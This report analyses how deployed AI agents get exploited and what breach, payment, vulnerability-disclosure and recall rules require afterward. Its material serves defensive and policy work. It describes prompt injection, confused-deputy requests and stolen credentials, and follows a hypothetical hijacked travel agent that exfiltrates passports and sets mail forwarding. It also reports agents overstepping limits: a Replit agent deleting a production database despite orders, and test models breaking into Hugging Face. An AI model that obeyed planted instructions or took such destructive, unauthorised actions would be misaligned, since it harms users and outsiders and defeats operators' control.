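# Disclosure and victim notification after deployed AI agents are exploited

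## Exploited agents, the people they harm and three older disclosure practices

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as email, browsers, databases or payment services. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, approve purchases and arrange travel. An attacker who gains influence over an agent can turn it against the people it serves, and the company that runs it then has to decide whom to tell, what to tell them and how soon. Three older practices deal with parts of that problem: data breach notification, coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities, and product recalls. Each developed in response to a different kind of failure, and the exploitation of an agent can resemble all three at once.

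### What a deployed agent is and who stands around it

Much of the definition depends on the word "goal". Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper that draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, contrast a goal, which takes many steps, with a task, which an ordinary AI system can often finish in one or a few exchanges. An incident with an ordinary system may therefore involve only one input and one output, while an incident with an agent runs through a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "tools" to mean the software through which an agent acts on its surroundings, for instance by fetching a web page or clicking a button. A manipulated model without tools produces bad text, while one with tools can also send that text to someone or pay someone.

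The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants it access to data and tools. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), traces an agent's behaviour to the developer, the deployer and the user, who sets the objective. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists slightly different roles under the European Union's AI Act: model providers, system providers and deployers. It warns that software providers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end-users who had little practical control. The same mismatch between responsibility and control affects disclosure, because the deployer usually knows the customers while the developer may hold the technical records.

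Tool providers run the mail service, payment processor or booking site that the agent calls. AEPD points out that each call can expose personal data to another company with its own privacy terms.

The user is whoever makes the initial request. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 92.5% of deployed agents mainly served people, with 52.2% serving employees of the organisation and 40.3% serving outside customers. An in-house agent's mistakes tend to harm outsiders less when a colleague can catch them, but the agent may still have access to email accounts, meeting notes and a customer database, which hold information about people who never used it and may not know it exists.

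Outsiders have no tie to the deployer. Agency law, the rules on acting for someone else, offers third parties some protection. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that if a principal has given signs that its agent may make a deal, the third party need not verify the agent's authority, and the principal bears the risk. That helps a hotel that accepted a booking. It does less for a stranger who receives a fraudulent message from a hijacked agent, since the stranger agreed to nothing. Outsiders can also lose out when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) relayed a news report of an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and could not reverse the change.

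"Victim" covers anyone the agent's actions harm, whether a user, a person whose data it held or an outsider. The breadth matters because an exploited agent can harm its operator's customers, or people those customers know, while the operator loses nothing. The operator may then have little reason of its own to look for the victims. Conventional security reporting, as Pustozerova and colleagues observe, assumes that the operator of the attacked system is the one harmed.

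### Four ways to exploit an agent

An agent is exploited when an outsider causes it to act against its deployer, its users or third parties. Outsiders do this in four main ways.

**Planted instructions.** Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a way to get text in front of the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool and a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the tool to approve it. The tool is vulnerable because its language model receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between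 instructions and data. SQL injection, a similar-looking flaw, was once widespread in databases, but programmers can prevent it by making the database treat supplied text strictly as data. David C argues that prompt injection may never be prevented as completely. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the name "agent hijacking" for cases where planted instructions lead to harmful actions.

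In a **deceptive request**, the attacker talks to the agent directly. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent with broad permission to install software patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Security specialists call a trusted system that uses its own privileges on behalf of a person who lacks them a "confused deputy". AEPD counts such requests as a direct form of prompt injection. The narrower usage of that term covers only planted instructions, which distinguishes attackers who talk to the agent from those who never interact with it.

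**Stolen credentials.** Agents prove their identity to other services with secret keys or tokens. ASD warns that thieves can take these where organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The thief can then act under the agent's name and bypass any restraints the deployer placed on the agent's behaviour, even if the language model has not malfunctioned.

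In another of ASD's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

The route affects how far the damage may have spread. A stolen key may endanger only the accounts it opens. A tampered component can sit inside the agents of many deployers who don't know of each other, and a poisoned web page can reach any agent that visits it. How common each route is remains unsettled. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise to elaborate attacks optimised against a particular model, because the older methods are cheaper and more reliable.

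### A poisoned hotel page

AEPD uses travel as its example of ordinary office work for an agent. The agent finds a trip in an employee's diary, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates and transport, buys the tickets and forwards the plan. Suppose a travel company offers a similar agent to the public. A customer, Ana, connects her mailbox, calendar and a saved payment card, and asks for three nights in Lisbon.

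An attacker has planted instructions in one of the hotel pages the agent opens. Over the next few minutes, the agent searches Ana's mailbox, finds the passport scans she and her sister exchanged last year, and sends them to an unknown address. It pays a deposit on a room that does not exist and deletes the confirmation email. It changes a setting to forward copies of Ana's future mail to the attacker. It emails a link to several of her colleagues from her account. Then it books a real hotel in Lisbon and tells her the trip is arranged.

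When a database leaks, someone copies records without authorization, and the company works out which tables were open and whose rows they contained. That may be hard, but there is basically one kind of harm. In Ana's case, the copying is only one step. She has also lost money and the email that would have alerted her to the loss, and the forwarding rule keeps harming her after the session has ended. Her sister may need a new passport, and her colleagues need to be told quickly not to open the link. Neither the sister nor the colleagues ever dealt with the travel company, which may not have their names on any customer list.

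The agent also did all of this under Ana's authority, so to her mail provider and her bank, the actions appeared to come from an account holder with a valid login. An agent would be of little use without such access, since much of the work worth automating requires a login, but the access makes it harder to tell afterward whether the user or the agent acted. For that reason, Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to record, for each tool call, whether the agent used a user's identity or a separate one.

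The story is invented, but testers have produced parts of it in simulation. CAISI gave agents legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces and planted malicious ones in the data they would encounter. One malicious task told the agent to email a user's five largest cloud files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. Others involved running a malicious program, or sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day. CAISI tested a model from October 2024, so the success rates are only of historical interest. The range of actions is still relevant because it depends on the agent's tools, not the model's age. An agent that can only search for hotels, for example, cannot forward anyone's email. David C sets the upper limit at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

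### A flaw, its use and its harm

Now suppose a security researcher rather than a criminal had written the hotel page and tried it on a test account. The flaw would be just as real, but there would be no victim like Ana to notify. People discussing "AI incidents" in public often don't distinguish such cases, so it helps to ask separately whether someone demonstrated a flaw, whether an attacker used it against a real target, and whether a real person was harmed.

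*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to 487 publicly disclosed events. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send data out without the user clicking on the malicious content. The paper cited for this case has "real-world exploit" in its title, but the registry codes the case as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. A month later a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. This was actual harm, but the agent failed without being exploited because there was no attacker.

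Whether a flaw was used in an attack is also a separate question from whether it caused harm. Of the registry's 110 records of attacks or attempts in the wild, 92 involved realised harm and 18 did not. Of the 199 flaws that came to light through responsible disclosure, only two involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues stress that these figures describe what reached the public and cannot give the rate at which agents fail. A "demonstrated" label means that no public source established a victim, but there may still have been one. If the travel company never checks its records, Ana's case will continue to be treated as a theoretical flaw.

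The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, distinguishes an AI "incident", which leads to harm such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights, from a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). A compromised agent with no established victim may fall outside a reporting duty that depends on harm, such as the EU AI Act's duty on serious incidents.

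### What the older practices are for

Breach notification exists so that people can protect themselves. They can cancel a stolen card, for example, or watch for accounts opened in their name after a passport scan leaks. Many laws also require the company to notify an authority, which lets someone outside the company check its response. The laws differ in their triggers and deadlines, but they all concern personal data, so they fit Ana's leaked passport easily and her lost deposit much less well.

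Coordinated vulnerability disclosure exists to get flaws fixed. A person who finds one reports it privately to the vendor, and the details become public once a fix is available or a deadline passes. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the process as gathering reports from finders, sharing them among those who need to act, and telling users and the public about the flaw and its remedy. This is a compromise between telling everyone everything at once and never telling anyone. According to CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?*, earlier research at Carnegie Mellon found neither extreme socially optimal. The parties still have to settle how much to release, to whom, and whether to wait until users have installed the fix or only until it is available.

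This practice is harder to apply to agents for two reasons. First, many agents run as online services, and CERT/CC notes that a vendor operating the service can repair a flaw on the spot, with public disclosure less common. The practice does extend to such companies. HSToday's *CISA Publishes Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that guidance from five cyber agencies addresses online service providers as well as software makers. Second, if David C is right that prompt injection may never go away entirely, a vendor can block one path and publish an advisory while the underlying weakness remains. Even an excellent advisory can only alert the travel company to the flaw in its agent, so Ana would still not learn from it that her mail is going to a stranger.

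A recall removes a danger and provides a remedy. The maker of a heater that catches fire tells the public, asks owners to stop using it, and offers a repair, a replacement or a refund. The other two practices have no real equivalent to this remedy and mostly leave people to act on what they have learned. The provider of a hosted agent could remove the danger far faster than any heater company, by switching off a tool or updating the agent for every customer overnight. But neither fix would return Ana's deposit, restore her deleted email or undo the forwarding rule in her mailbox.

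The travel company has to work out what it should tell Ana, her sister and her colleagues, the regulator, the agent's developer, and other companies running the same product. It also has to find out what happened, which may not be possible. It would have to start from the action log, the time-stamped record of what the agent read, which tools it called and under whose identity. ASD cautions that actions under a trusted agent's identity can leave logs that look legitimate, and that some tools operate outside the system's monitoring. Running the same request again may not help either, since an agent can act differently on identical prompts. If the company can't tell whether its agent opened the poisoned page in forty sessions or four thousand, it doesn't yet know how many other people are in Ana's position.

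## What data breach law requires when an agent is exploited

A travel company whose agent has read a hotel page containing planted malicious instructions may have three days to report to a regulator, long before it knows whether forty sessions were affected or four thousand. The deadline comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which Britain kept in nearly the same form after leaving the Union. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so companies there deal with fifty separate state laws. American legislators mostly had stolen records in mind when they wrote those laws. The GDPR defines a breach more broadly, and its definition fits a hijacked agent surprisingly well for a text from 2016.

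### Whether a hijacked agent causes a "personal data breach"

Article 4 of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that results in "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" personal data. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so it includes an email about someone's hotel as well as a passport number.

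Most of what happened to Ana fits the definition of a data breach. The agent disclosed her and her sister's passport scans, destroyed a confirmation email, and set up a forwarding rule that continues to disclose her mail. The loss of her deposit falls outside the definition because it was a loss of money, not data.

The law firm HSF Kramer concluded in July 2026 that the legal definition of a data breach depends on the security failure and its consequences, and has never required a human perpetrator. The firm considered the question after AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

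The word "unauthorised" is harder to apply, because Ana's mail provider saw a valid login using permissions she had granted. But she gave the agent access to her mailbox so that it could book a trip. Neither she nor the travel company agreed to send passports to a stranger, and technical permission to send email is poor evidence that anyone did. A company reluctant to report might still argue that every step was authorised. That argument is weaker still for the deleted message, because the definition covers accidental destruction and alteration.

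AEPD takes a similar line in its guide to agents. It divides threats into those from authorised processing, such as keeping data too long, and those from unauthorised processing, which include prompt injection and illicit access to an agent's memory. The guide is advice about managing risk and doesn't settle what counts as a breach, but a regulator that considers the processing unauthorised would probably consider the resulting disclosure unauthorised too.

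A company could also argue that no security measure failed, because the agent read a web page as its makers intended. This argument seems hard to defend if an outsider took control of the agent's actions. It is stronger when an agent deletes records by mistake and no attacker is involved.

On 14 September 2026, the same Spanish regulator, AEPD, announced in *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* the first breach notified to it in which an AI agent reportedly carried out the attack. The agent, running on a well-known language model, looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for flaws on its own, found one, and used it to alter personal data and reach invoices.

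The agent was the attacker's own, not a hijacked one that the victim company had deployed. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) described the agent as acting on its own, whereas AEPD, the Spanish regulator, wrote that a third party had apparently used it as a tool to link the stages of an attack. The facts came from the affected organisation, and the regulator had yet to analyse them. AEPD declined to infer a statistical trend from one notification or to conclude that the model's provider had been compromised. The case is still useful on the narrow point about credentials, because the organisation reported a breach even though the intruder had a working login.

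### When the 72 hours begin

Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data must notify its national regulator promptly, and if feasible within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of the breach. The only exception is a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the organisation takes longer than 72 hours, it must explain the delay.

Under Guidelines 9/2022 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, an organisation is aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly to find out. Suppose Ana complains on Monday about a strange message in her sent folder, and on Wednesday an engineer finds the poisoned page in the agent's log and sees that the passport scans were sent out. The notification deadline probably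 runs from Wednesday, even if nobody has counted the other victims yet, because, as HSF Kramer stress, it depends on when the organisation became aware of the breach and not on when it finishes investigating.

If the company instead learned from a security advisory that its agent product had a flaw, it would have good reason to search its logs but wouldn't yet know of a breach. If the logs recorded too little, it might never find out whether one had occurred. Kroll's *The Regulatory Cliff Edge* (2026) warns that organisations without proper monitoring of their agents may become aware of a breach days or weeks late. Kroll says that in most deployments, organisations can't see the prompts, the inputs and outputs of tools, or the intermediate planning steps. However, Kroll sells security services and gives no figures to support "most". Its example is the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, which has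 no documented victim, so it shows how a leak might go unnoticed but not how a real company missed its deadline.

The deadline plausibly gives deployers an incentive to keep fewer records. A deployer that records little will become aware of breaches later, or never, and so will face the notification deadline less often than a careful competitor. The GDPR counters this with its general duty of security and a recital that expects organisations to have measures for establishing immediately whether a breach has occurred. A regulator can therefore penalise a company for being unable to detect a breach, but only after learning that one occurred.

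A notification to the regulator describes the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken or proposed, and names a contact. It also gives the categories and approximate numbers of people and records affected, where possible. Because those details are required only where possible, the travel company may report that it has confirmed one affected agent session and is still examining several thousand, then supply the rest in stages.

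The company must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it decides not to report. The record must describe the facts, the effects and the remedial action in enough detail for the regulator to check compliance. This may be the most valuable duty in Article 33 when an agent is exploited, because it applies however low the risk. But nobody outside the company sees the record unless the regulator requests it.

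Other deadlines can apply at the same time. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for listed sectors, requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, whether or not the incident affected personal data. Ana's travel company may fall outside the listed sectors, and even if it doesn't, an incident confined to a few customers may not count as significant.

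### Which company has to notify

The GDPR assigns these duties by role. The controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, notifies the regulator and the affected people. The processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller about any breach without undue delay. The GDPR sets no fixed number of hours for this and makes no exception for breaches that pose little risk.

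The law is easy to apply when a single company builds and runs everything, but agents usually involve several companies. In the simplest reading of Ana's case, the travel company is the controller, the developer that hosts the agent for it is a processor, and the model provider is a further processor working for the developer. Ana's mail provider has its own relationship with her, and its security worked as designed. If the model provider spots the attack first, its warning has to go through the developer before it reaches the travel company, which has the duty to report. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the controller counts as aware once its processor has informed it, so any delay along the way postpones the start of the 72-hour reporting period.

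AEPD describes an agent as a means of carrying out processing, and notes that the same agent can serve several operations. The legal roles therefore attach to each operation rather than to the product. A developer is a processor when it handles mailbox contents for the travel company. If it keeps those contents to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use and has its own duty to notify if the copies leak.

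Consumer agents raise a harder problem because the GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal purposes, and Ana was planning a holiday. The travel company might argue that she was the controller and the company only her processor, because she set the goal and connected the mailbox. The company would then have to notify Ana, but nobody would have to notify the regulator or her sister. The argument is probably a bad one, because the company chose the tools and the agent's safeguards, and a recital says the regulation still applies to firms that provide the means for such personal processing. The Spanish guide doesn't cover domestic use of agents, but it does list shifting all responsibility onto the user as a threat.

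A supplier may also be neither a controller nor a processor. If an attacker tampers with a component that the developer downloads and runs on its own machines, the component's author may never handle Ana's data. Article 33 would then not require the author to warn anyone, even though the author may be the only party able to identify every deployer that has the tampered version installed.

### What the affected people must hear

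Article 34 requires the controller to notify individuals without undue delay when a breach is likely to result in a high risk to their rights and freedoms. It sets no 72-hour limit. The notice must describe the breach in clear and plain language, give a contact, and set out the likely consequences and the measures the controller has taken or recommends.

Passport scans in the hands of a known attacker would very likely meet the high-risk test. The law requires notice to the people whose data the breach affected, whether or not they are customers, so Ana's sister is entitled to a message as well as Ana. It is less clear whether Ana's colleagues are entitled to one, because the agent used their addresses to send them a malicious link, and the link endangers them more than anyone learning their addresses does. A cautious company would warn them that afternoon, before a lawyer settles the question.

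Companies needn't notify individuals in three cases, though the first two are harder to rely on when an agent has been exploited. The first is when encryption or a similar measure made the data unreadable to the intruder, but an agent working under Ana's login reads her mail unencrypted. The second is when later measures have removed the high risk. Deleting the forwarding rule stops further leaks but doesn't recover the scans already sent. The third is when contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, in which case the company can make a public announcement instead. That may be the only practical way to reach outsiders whose names appear in thousands of mailboxes, although someone who has never heard of the travel company has little reason to read its announcements.

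The regulator can order a company to notify individuals if it disagrees with the company's assessment of the risk. The regulator can use this power only if it knows about the breach.

### California and Maine

American state laws generally list the types of sensitive data they cover. California's Civil Code requires notice when an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal information, which usually means a name together with a listed item. The list includes social security, driver's licence and passport numbers, medical information, biometric data, and card numbers combined with any code needed to use them. A username or email address also counts if the intruder obtained a password or security answer that opens the account.

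Since 1 January 2026, companies have had to notify California residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach or being told of it. They may take longer if law enforcement needs the delay, or if they need the time to determine the breach's scope and restore the system. A company that notifies more than 500 residents must send a sample of the notice to the state attorney general within 15 days of notifying them. California has no general exception for breaches that seem unlikely to cause harm.

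Ana's passport number is on the list, but the definition also requires that the business itself "maintained" the information, and her scans sat in a mailbox run by another company. If the travel company's systems kept a copy while the agent worked, the statute clearly applies. If the agent moved the file directly from her mailbox to the attacker, the travel company can argue that it never maintained the data, while the mail provider can point to a valid login. A law written for a company's own records is hard to apply to a product designed to act on records kept elsewhere.

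The statute also has an exception for good-faith acquisition by "an employee or agent" of the business. The drafters meant a human or corporate agent. Even if a court read "agent" to include software, the exception does not apply if someone uses the information improperly or discloses it further without authority.

Maine's shorter list includes social security numbers, driver's licence numbers, usable card numbers and account passwords, but not passport numbers, so the scans alone would not require notification there. But Maine defines a breach to include unauthorised "acquisition, release or use" of the data. An attacker who causes an agent to spend from a saved card has arguably used the card number without ever seeing it. Maine's wording might cover this, while California's statute would not because it requires acquisition.

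Most businesses in Maine must investigate promptly and notify residents if someone has misused their information or if misuse is reasonably possible. They must do so within 30 days of becoming aware of the breach and identifying its scope. If an agent has poor logs, identifying the scope could take most of a year, and the 30 days begin only afterwards. Businesses must also notify the state regulator, regardless of how many residents are affected, whereas California sets a minimum of 500. The attorney general's office publishes filings, including Meta's.

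### The EU's proposal to report fewer breaches

The European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 33 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws published on 19 November 2025. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify regulators. They must currently report a breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk", but under the proposal they would have to report only if a high risk is likely (LexBlog, 2025). The threshold for notifying individuals under Article 34 would stay the same, and there would still be no fixed deadline for doing so.

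The threshold matters more than the extra day, as Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) also concludes. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomes the extra day but expects it to make little difference for most companies, because initial reports will remain very general and the detail will follow later.

One argument for the changes is that companies now send regulators many reports about minor breaches, which take work to write and read. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, backed both the longer deadline and the higher threshold in a joint opinion in February 2026. They said the changes could cut administrative work significantly without reducing protection. Their support carries weight because regulators would be giving up information, and because the same opinion opposed other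 parts of the package. The Commission's savings estimate is weaker evidence because the figure of at least €5 billion by 2029, given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* (2025), covers the whole package.

Agents are a reason to hesitate over the proposed rule. When an ordinary email is misdirected, a company can judge the risk fairly well because it knows what the message contained and who received it. After an agent has followed planted instructions, the company may not know what the agent opened or which other sessions loaded the same page. Under the present rule, that uncertainty tends to favour reporting, since the company can hardly show that a risk is unlikely. The proposed rule would reverse the default, so a company that knew little about what happened would have little evidence of the high risk that triggers a report.

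Regulators would also lose a check on that judgement. Today they receive reports of breaches that companies consider risky but not highly risky, and they can order a company to notify individuals if they think it has underestimated the danger. If the two thresholds were aligned, a company that wrongly rated Ana's case below high risk would tell neither her nor the regulator, and the incident would appear only in its internal record.

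The Commission also proposed a single EU portal for breach and cyber incident reports. A company would submit one report, and the portal would send it to each authority entitled to it under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws. The portal would not change the other laws' deadlines. According to Bright Defense, companies would have to use it starting 18 months after the law enters into force, or 24 months if testing finds that the portal is not ready.

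Member states disliked the central portal. By June 2026, more than a dozen governments supported national entry points that could exchange reports with one another, according to Pisonero's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Denmark said in comments published by the Council of the EU that it would have preferred a stronger simplification mandate. The Council, which represents the governments, adopted national portals and provisions on cross-border notifications in its negotiating position of 21 October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. How well those national systems connect matters a great deal for an agent with customers in twenty countries.

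Work on a common form has moved faster. The EDPB adopted a breach notification template on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 5 August. The template is mainly for national authorities to build into their own reporting tools, and the EDPB has not set a timetable while the portal remains unsettled. If the form recorded the agent's role, comparable reports from every country would make it easier to notice when one poisoned page had affected several deployers.

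None of the proposed changes is law. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported in November that the Council wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies report, but that no obligation had yet changed. Talks between the institutions can't start until Parliament agrees its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December that Parliament had paused its negotiations after a split inside the EPP, Parliament's largest group. The 72-hour limit and the lower threshold remain in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026, is a separate measure.

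### Purchases, deletions, messages and changed settings

The duty to notify under breach law depends on what happened to data, so an agent can do a good deal of damage before that duty arises. The table applies the three laws to each thing the agent did to Ana, assuming for comparison that all three protected her. It reflects a reading of the statutes' wording, which courts could interpret differently.

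| What the agent did | GDPR | California | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent passport scans to a stranger | Breach, probably high risk | Breach if the company maintained the scans | Passport numbers not listed |
| Paid a deposit on a fake room | Loss of money alone is not a breach | No acquisition of the card number | Possibly, as unauthorised use of the card number |
| Deleted the confirmation email | Breach, as destruction of personal data | No | No |
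| Forwarded future mail to the attacker | Breach, still continuing | Only if the mail contains listed data | Only if the mail contains listed data |
| Sent colleagues a malicious link | Arguable, through misuse of their addresses | No | No |

Because the attacker took the passports, the GDPR requires the company to write to Ana, and a decent letter would also mention the deposit and the forwarding rule. If he had only paid himself a deposit, the company might not have had to notify her.

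The gap is wider in business settings. In ASD's procurement scenario, an attacker uses an agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. A contract between two companies may contain little personal data beyond the signatories' names, and changing its price doesn't endanger anyone's privacy. An exploited agent might also wipe a code repository or open a firewall. NIS2 may require the company to report the incident to the authorities if the company is in scope and the disruption is significant, and EU law separately requires manufacturers to tell users about exploited flaws in their products. But breach law gives a supplier no general right to be told that its contract price was changed.

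Messages that an exploited agent sends in someone's name are perhaps the most neglected harm. The recipients are often strangers to the deployer, and they need to be warned within hours that the message they received is a threat. A breach notice, by contrast, normally tells people what someone else has learned about them.

### How far payment rules fill the gap

Consumers have strong protection against payments they didn't authorise. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer has up to 13 months to report the payment. A bank's record that someone used the card doesn't necessarily prove consent. If the bank never required strong authentication, such as a code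 sent to the customer's phone, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

When an agent is exploited, it may be unclear whether the customer consented to the payment. Suppose she gave the agent her card and asked it to book a hotel, and it paid a deposit on what looked like a hotel. Her bank could argue that she authorised the agent to make such payments and that it chose badly. She could reply that she consented to a hotel booking and an attacker used the agent to steal from her. Her argument is stronger if the agent exceeded a spending limit or paid someone with no connection to travel.

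Regulation E, the US rule on debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts, could hurt Ana here. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else starts without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. But under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a card and authority to another person, such as a family member or co-worker, is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, until the consumer tells the bank to stop. A bank could argue that the same applies to the travel company. Ana would reply that the attacker started the transfer and that she never gave him anything. The drafters did not have to consider an AI agent that a web page could take over partway through a task.

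If the transfer counts as unauthorised, how much she recovers depends on how quickly she reports it. For a lost or stolen card, her liability is capped at $50 if she reports within two business days of learning of the loss, and at $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report within 60 days of the bank statement that shows the first unauthorised transfer, she may be liable for the full amount of any later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

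American credit card holders can dispute a charge for services that weren't delivered as agreed, generally within 60 days of the statement. A charge for a room that doesn't exist clearly qualifies, so Ana could dispute it even if the issuer insisted that her agent had permission to pay.

Business customers get much less protection because Regulation E covers only consumers. Most American states apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code to corporate transfers. Under Article 4A, the customer generally bears the loss if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith and the payment order came through someone who had gained access to the customer's systems. A hijacked procurement agent submits its orders through those systems with valid credentials.

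These rules all decide who bears a loss after somebody has noticed it, but none of them requires the travel company to tell Ana that its agent paid a criminal. She has to find the payment herself, and the agent deleted the confirmation. Most people would skim past a €90 deposit on their statement if the payee had "hotel" in its name and they had booked a hotel that week.

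## Rules on exploited software flaws and on product recalls

Breach law and payment rules left Ana to find the fake deposit on her own. Vulnerability disclosure and product recalls start from a product defect rather than from what happened to someone's data, so they could in principle cover harms that breach law misses. Vulnerability disclosure was a voluntary custom among security researchers for decades, until the EU made part of it compulsory in September 2026. Recall law has bound manufacturers for much longer.

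### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that text on a hotel page can make the travel company's agent send email. She reports it privately to the vendor that can fix it, normally the agent's developer. If the developer ignores her, or if several companies' products share the flaw, she can ask CERT/CC to step in. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre tries to verify the report and decides whether to take it on. It declines some valid reports because the flaw is minor or because staff lack the time. If it accepts the report, it contacts the vendor and starts planning a public note.

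Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a software flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may change the date if attackers are already exploiting the flaw or if the fix requires changing an established standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it. A vendor that commits to releasing a fix within two weeks after the deadline may get an extension. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit drops to seven days. Google Project Zero (2019) defends these deadlines on the grounds that its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and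 many fixes took over six months.

The published advisory usually carries a CVE, a public identifier for one specific flaw. The vendor or coordinator files a record, which also feeds the US National Vulnerability Database, according to CERT/CC's diagram of the process. With the identifier, different organizations can be sure they mean the same flaw. A hospital can compare the affected versions with its own inventory to find the machines that need a patch, but it can't learn from the record whether an attacker got in before then.

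### Why hosted agents strain the model

Most of this timetable exists because users have to install the fix themselves. Willis (2025), announcing a change to Project Zero's policy, noted that a flaw is only fixed for users once they install the update on their device. With a hosted agent, the developer's update protects every customer at once. The 30-day wait then protects nobody, and the developer may see little reason to publish anything. Some developers have fixed agent flaws without publishing an advisory.

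The remaining reason to publish is that somebody may have used the flaw before it was fixed. An ordinary advisory tells people to update, but the travel company needs to know on which dates the flaw could be exploited and what to look for in its logs, so that it can find Ana. The 45-day and 90-day deadlines were not designed for that message, and even seven days would be slow for Ana.

CVEs are also hard to apply to hosted agents. A hospital can look up the version of its database software, but a developer may change an agent's model, instructions and tools every week without giving deployers a version number to check. The flaw may also lie in how tools are combined. A browsing tool and a mail tool can each work as intended, while the agent that connects them lets a stranger's web page send mail from a user's account.

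Publishing the details could also help other attackers. Project Zero argues that releasing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help, because the flaw is usually only one part of a working attack and building the rest takes considerable skill. But it concedes that attackers who do reuse published flaws favour those that take little extra work, such as design flaws. Planted instructions can be a paragraph of plain English that anyone can copy onto another page. If the underlying weakness survives the fix, as David C expects, a reworded paragraph may work too. That is a good reason to withhold the exact text for longer than usual, but it doesn't justify silence about the attack itself.

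### Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of connected hardware and software. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. *Get Ready*, by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, notes that companies had mostly shared information about flaws voluntarily until then.

The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their product and any severe incident affecting its security. They must report in the following stages, and both early deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the vulnerability or incident.

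- Within 24 hours, an early warning that lists the member states where the product is available, as far as the manufacturer knows.
- Within 72 hours, a notification describing the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what the manufacturer has done, and what users can do.
- Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available, a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, including anything known about the attacker. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

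If nobody produces a mitigation for an exploited flaw, the 14-day period never starts. But switching off a tool or adding a confirmation step would probably count as a mitigation, so a developer of agents could not put off the deadline this way for long.

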